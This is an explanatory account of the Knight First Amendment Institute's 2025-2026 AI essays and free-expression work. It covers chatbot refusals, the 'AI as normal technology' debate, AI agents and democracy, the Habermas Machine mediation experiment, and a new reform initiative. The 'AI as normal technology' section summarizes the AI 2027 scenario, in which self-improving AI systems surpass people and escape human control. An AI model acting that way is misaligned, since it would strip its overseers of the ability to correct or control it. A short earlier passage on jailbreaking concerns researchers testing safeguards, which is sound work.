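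The First Amendment offers these users little help. If a chatbot refuses to write a demagogue's speech for a novelist, the decision belongs to a private company, just as it does when a platform deletes a post. If officials order the company to change the chatbot's answers, the amendment may apply, but in April 2025 courts had not settled how far it protects a chatbot's output. Arun's argument offers another basis for protection, the user's right to receive information. If officials only pressure the company in private, the dispute is about jawboning, the subject of Glenn Bass's closed meeting in 2023.

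The organizers asked how to protect expression from both companies and the state, which is difficult because a remedy against one can strengthen the other. For example, a law requiring politically neutral chatbots would limit companies' power over their users, but officials would have to decide which answers count as neutral. Eugene Volokh had raised a similar objection to laws against lies about the government.

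The organizers' account of alignment is somewhat one-sided. Some refusals protect a company's reputation, but others keep instructions for weapons away from people who might use them, and the case for letting users write freely is much weaker there. Jailbreaking is also complicated, because a novelist, a safety researcher and a criminal may all type the same request, and the company cannot tell them apart from the words alone. Researchers need some room to jailbreak models because they test safeguards by trying to break them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists an earlier argument by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that such tests should have legal and technical protection, much like the protection the Institute wanted for people who study social media.

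The panel also discussed what the organizers called "unprecedented political intervention" in research on AI risks. Officials who steer such research can keep the public from learning of a danger without banning anyone from discussing it. The law offers limited protection here because government has more freedom to choose which studies it pays for than to punish a scientist for publishing a result. Glenn Bass had discussed a related problem, political pressure on government health experts, with Amy Kapczynski in 2020.

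Chenoweth took up the panel's discussion of democratic decline in a talk transcribed as *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025). Chenoweth said that over the past 125 years nonviolent mass movements against governments had succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, but that the success rates of both had fallen sharply. Successful movements draw in many kinds of people, win over police officers, soldiers and officials, make repression backfire, and vary their tactics. Autocrats have learned to counter each of these strengths by buying or enforcing loyalty, dominating the flow of information, jailing selected opponents instead of attacking crowds, and setting groups against one another. Chenoweth thought AI helped them mainly with the last three.

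Chenoweth, who admitted knowing very little about AI, wanted movements to use it too, for translation, legal documents, mapping allies and testing plans. One example came from Russia's 2018 municipal elections, where a group trained software to search polling-station video for unusual movements at the ballot box and found hundreds of instances of ballot stuffing. This is good evidence that AI can help document fraud, but not that it helps movements win. Chenoweth warned activists against entering sensitive plans into platforms with no commitment to human rights. They also pointed out that an AI strategy coach would learn mostly from past campaigns, whose lessons may no longer hold, and called for a way to assess whether such tools help or hinder movements.

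## AI essays, public views and new work, 2025 and 2026

The AI project's first essays appeared within days of the April 2025 symposium, and more followed into 2026. Those on the Knight First Amendment Institute's AI page range from Daniel Susskind's on what work will remain for people to a proposal by Rachel Kim and colleagues for an index of who holds power over AI. The writers disagree about how quickly AI will change society and what a democracy should want from it. The essays present their writers' own views, as the Institute's earlier essays did. The Institute itself has urged a federal appeals court to reject an attempt by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block a California law requiring disclosures about the data used to train generative AI.

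### AI as normal technology

The most debated essay, by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, came out on April 15, 2025, four days after the symposium. Narayanan had led the algorithmic amplification project with Glenn Bass. She already knew Kapoor's work, since Columbia Engineering's *Using AI to Improve the Information Environment* advertised that she would interview him at the campus event that February.

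In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use the title phrase to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and advise how to treat it. They reject treating AI as a separate species that may soon outthink its makers. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

The prediction depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. Narayanan illustrates the stages from invention to adaptation in conference slides. The large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps, and people and organizations adapt later to what has become possible. Each stage has its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's spread through safety-critical fields to lag decades behind its technical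 abilities, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can be adopted. For the same reason, they put little weight on exam scores. A model's passing a medical exam is evidence of progress in methods, but a hospital still has to find out whether a product built on the model helps patients.

They apply this to policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, which examines accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommends that governments reduce uncertainty about AI and make society resilient to catastrophic risks. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes or lost jobs, so legislators cannot cite it as a reason to leave those harms unaddressed.

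The main objection is that AI companies may not have to wait for anyone else to adopt their products. It comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, which Henry Farrell (2025) discusses alongside the Princeton essay in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. In the scenario, companies use AI to speed up AI research, the better models speed it up further, and within a few years the systems surpass people and begin to escape human control. A hospital's caution would not slow this loop, because the company that builds the model is also the first to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the technology, so better technical design cannot remove them. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI research itself has such bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of air traffic control,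 which still relies on decades-old equipment, is poor evidence on that question.

Alexander answered the essay directly, and others have since made similar arguments. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain why people read it, but it isn't evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

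Narayanan and Kapoor returned to their thesis in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in the thesis had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They called the surge strange and said that readers won over by the release might not have understood the thesis. They were right not to treat one weak model as confirmation, but by the same reasoning one strong model would not refute their view. They acknowledged that the worldview can look almost tautological, so it helps to ask which of their claims could turn out to be wrong.

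AI advanced a great deal in 2026, proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These results barely weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, which allows for rapid improvement in methods. Forecasting is a better test because they wrote that trained teams of human forecasters with simple tools can already extract almost all the useful information from the available evidence. That claim would be wrong if AI systems became much better at forecasting than such teams.

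Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong to dismiss self-improvement if AI systems that help build their successors sped up progress despite the outside bottlenecks. Their prediction about hospitals and other cautious institutions covers decades and is still unresolved after twenty months.

They have since written another piece for the Institute, "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

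### AI agents and democratic resilience

Seth Lazar, the Institute's AI advisor, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar expected faster change. Their *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can independently pursue a long and complex series of actions toward a goal and revise its plans as circumstances change. A language model alone is not an agent, because it has no memory and can only respond to a prompt. Developers turn it into one by adding software that supplies it with information, lets it operate other programs, and helps it remember and plan.

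Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent with task-autonomy can finish an assignment without supervision, such as researching a question and returning a report. An agent with role-autonomy would also decide which questions to research, as an employee does. They write about agents that match competent or expert people on a wide range of tasks but still need someone to start them. By late 2026 agents often completed software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the premise has largely come true in that field.

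They look for features of agents that make a benefit or harm to democracy more likely, given the pressures democracies already face, rather than forecasting whether agents will be good or bad for democracy overall. According to the figures they cite, the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion of the world's 7.5 billion in 2016 to 2.3 billion of 8.2 billion in 2024. They are wary of blaming technology for everything because democracies were already under pressure. They note that many people predicted synthetic content would bring democracies down, but that it has so far proved more or less irrelevant beside the other threats.

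For similar reasons they doubt that elections are where agents will matter most. Changing people's votes is very difficult, and when a tool gives one party an advantage, the other party usually has it by the next election. They care more about the balance between taking part in politics and delegating it. They argue that participation lets people show their commitment through the effort it takes. If an agent can write to a legislator in seconds, a thousand letters no longer show that a thousand people cared enough to write. Delegation is also valuable, because governments need expertise and citizens have other things to do. An agent that followed a planning dispute for a busy resident might bring that resident into politics for the first time.

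Lazar and Cuéllar want developers to design "agents for democracy" that reinforce institutions, but they warn against depending on these agents and say the urgent task is to rebuild the institutions themselves. They accept that agents may stay unreliable for years, as self-driving cars did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much slower transition but also recommend resilience, so a government could start some of this work before deciding who is right about the pace.

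### The dispute over AI mediation

The essays disagree most clearly about whether AI can help citizens reach agreement. On one side is *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), whose eleven authors include several from Google DeepMind. It begins with what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want everyone to take part, count equally and think issues through, but they can rarely have all three. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally without making them deliberate, while a citizens' assembly deliberates on equal terms but has room for very few people.

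Their evidence is an earlier experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. People in groups of about five each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system combined the opinions into a statement for the whole group, the participants privately criticized it, and the system revised it. Each question took about 15 minutes.

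The system chooses its statement by simulating an election. One language model writes many candidate statements, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Suppose there are three statements and five participants. The second model predicts that two participants would rank the statements A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. B, the compromise, wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, even though A and C each have more first-choice votes.

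To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The system's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the system can outperform a professional mediator.

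A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues say in their summary that outside judges also rated the statements higher for perceived fairness, but in the detailed results the raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the group's views fairly or included the minority's.

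The evidence that criticism improved the statements is stronger. In three further rounds of testing, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check whether they just liked whatever they had worked on longest, the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the system sometimes revised its statement without seeing them. Participants ranked the statements higher when the system had used their criticisms.

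The groups also became less divided after mediation, but not when people merely exchanged opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. Support for the majority's position grew, which could mean that the system pressured the minority into agreeing, but the first statements gave minority views roughly their proportional weight and the revised ones gave them more. The main findings also held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

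The participants never spoke to one another, so their deliberation was still limited. At an event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Tessler conceded that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and loses the emotional cues and personal bonds of in-person discussion. He hoped to combine it with conventional meetings.

In "AI and Democratic Publics", an essay for the Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han call the Habermas Machine new and potentially important, but they think research on AI and democracy has focused on the wrong model of politics. In that model, disinterested individuals reason together for a while and then go home. In their view, citizens form their opinions within families, churches, unions and parties, and enter politics because they belong to a group or a cause. A losing side accepts defeat because it expects to compete again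 and may win next time. Lasting organizations sustain that expectation in a way that a temporary panel of strangers cannot.

The two essays draw opposite lessons from the long American debate over which patients should receive donated kidneys. The Tessler essay presents the new allocation formula as a triumph of public consultation whose only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. Farrell and Han, who put the process at a decade, think the time was part of the achievement. Doctors, patients and donor families with conflicting interests had to keep dealing with one another, and they became a public that could accept a rough compromise. A machine that wrote the same compromise in an afternoon would not have built those relationships.

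Farrell and Han's other example is ISAIAH, a multifaith organizing group in Minnesota that brings together 46 Islamic centers and community organizations, 500 child-care centers, churches, rural organizers and students. It belonged to a coalition that won a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-vote majority in the state senate. Its members brought their own interests to the group and kept renegotiating them.

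Neither side has shown enough to make its case. The experiment measured whether people endorsed a statement within about an hour, not whether they would stand by it a month later or accept a law based on it. Farrell and Han chose two cases in which organized groups reached a bargain, but groups with strong loyalties also produce deadlock, and two successes do not show how often that happens. They also admit that they exaggerated the contrast and accept that deliberation may supplement political competition.

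Their objection is strongest on power. The Habermas Machine counts each participant once, whereas a union or a party has influence because it can withhold support from a deal. Agreement among five strangers does not bind anyone who can do that. The system might still help in such negotiations, for example by drafting terms for rival organizations that already have to deal with each other. An experiment that followed real organizations for a year would be a better test of this than another one with strangers.

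Farrell developed the point in "AI as Social Technology" (May 2026), written with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce unmanageable amounts of information to something people can act on, as a price summarizes the conditions of production. Every such simplification leaves something out, and a statistical model trained to do well on average will do worse in rare situations, often those of small groups. Farrell and Shalizi therefore doubt that artificial general intelligence will create a bureaucracy free of the old conflicts over whom its categories serve. They reject the *AI 2027* story, but Farrell is also dissatisfied with "normal technology" because he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor offer few specific arguments about the social consequences.

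### Glenn Bass's views in November 2025

Glenn Bass has not publicly taken a side in these disputes. She gave the fullest statement of her recent views in an interview that Madeline Senate recorded on November 14, 2025. Senate mentioned platform algorithms and artificial intelligence and asked whether new technology had expanded or hindered free expression. Glenn Bass answered about the internet and technology in general. She said that ten or fifteen years earlier, people in her field had hoped global connectivity would bring a new wave of democracy, and that now everyone thought technology was enabling authoritarianism. She saw some truth in both views, and though she shared the current worries, she still valued how far the internet had widened access to information and helped people organize.

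Her most direct recorded comment on AI itself came at the February 2024 symposium, where, Bernard reported, she warned against assuming that generative AI would be harder to work through than earlier media crises. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, but she was speaking about media and public debate, so it does not show that she shares their predictions about superintelligence.

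She was more specific about social media, telling Senate that most users want platforms to act against false information on important matters such as vaccines. She doubted that platforms could do this accurately, because people post more than anyone can grasp. Platforms either remove too much, including posts that most people would not consider false, or leave up posts that make users wonder why they are there. In 2021 she had criticized Facebook for treating a design problem as a decision about one account, and she still did not expect better individual decisions to solve it.

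Her preferred remedy was to give users more control. They can leave a platform they dislike, as some left Twitter after Elon Musk took over. She also saw promise in newer services such as Bluesky, where users have more say over what they see. Mike Masnick had proposed a similar idea in the Institute's *Free Speech Futures* series. She acknowledged that users have only so many platforms to choose from, which weakens the threat to leave. User control also helps less with falsehoods that readers enjoy than with posts they would rather not see.

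She distinguished universities' own failings from the government's. She declined to judge the F that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression gave Columbia for its speech climate, because she did not know the method well enough, but she called many campuses' recent record "pretty dismal". She said private universities may set their own rules but should still follow First Amendment principles and apply the rules equally to everyone.

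She called the Trump administration's pressure on universities "entirely inappropriate and unconstitutional". The administration was withholding research money that universities depend on, and a university that sued might win and still go years without it. She thought the law favored the universities and wished more of them had fought. She and the Institute had criticized those that settled, and Columbia, which co-founded the Institute, was among the universities that had made agreements. In May 2025 she had already written the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Institute Update* announcing a closed meeting on when government may regulate speech through conditions on federal funding.

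She agreed that the United States was experiencing democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions and rights by those in power. She cited the pressure on universities and the lawsuits against major media companies, which she considered frivolous but some companies had settled. Ordinary people gave her more hope than elite institutions did, because they had joined large protests that October and voted the week before the interview. She said repair would take years and require new laws to limit the government's ability to make such threats.

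### Reconstructing Free Expression

Three months later the Institute began work on proposals for such laws. It launched the "Reconstructing Free Expression" initiative on February 11, 2026, according to NDTV (2026). In the Institute's *New Knight Institute Initiative to Focus on Reconstructing Free Expression After Trump*, executive director Jameel Jaffer said the Institute would keep suing the administration but also wanted to look past the current crisis. The Institute planned to identify the weaknesses in law, institutions and norms that the administration had exploited, and to propose repairs. The initiative included closed meetings, an essay series, a year-end report with a "blueprint for reform", and public events to build support for it.

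The steering committee included Institute staff and four law professors, among them Jamal Greene and Genevieve Lakier, both former visiting scholars at the Institute. David Pozen and Amy Kapczynski, also former visiting scholars, were due to attend the first meeting on February 20. The Institute did not say which of its staff would lead the work. Glenn Bass said in the announcement that the aim was to repair the damage to constitutional rights and "to expand the set of tools available to protect them".

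This initiative brings research closer to advocacy than the AI project did, because the Institute intends to choose among proposals and campaign for those it selects. The AI project could leave disagreements among its essays unresolved. Nadine Farid Johnson, the Institute's policy director, wanted to give legislators measures they could act on quickly.

Lakier wrote one of the first essays, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Anti-Authoritarian First Amendment and Its Limits* (2026). She considers where First Amendment doctrine falls short of the courts' own justification for protecting speech, that no single authority should control knowledge and opinion. Several of the Institute's later essays are about practical mechanisms. In *Reimagining FOIA's Technology Infrastructure* (2026), Margaret Kwoka writes that fewer than ten percent of Freedom of Information Act requests end in full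 release of the records, then discusses the technology behind the system. David Schulz argues for open court records in *Bring Judicial Transparency Into the Internet Age* (2026).

Other 2026 pieces from the Knight First Amendment Institute deal with pressure on the press. In *What a Corrupt Chicago Mayor Can Teach Congress About Libel Suits*, Matthew Schafer looks back at Mayor William Hale Thompson's feud with the *Chicago Tribune* in the 1920s. In *Beyond Fighting Mergers and Censorship, to Finding and Funding New Models*, Matt Wood argues that advocates must keep resisting censorship and media consolidation while they also look for new ways to pay for journalism. In early December 2026, the institute's *Reconstructing Free Expression* project page still described the year-end report as forthcoming.
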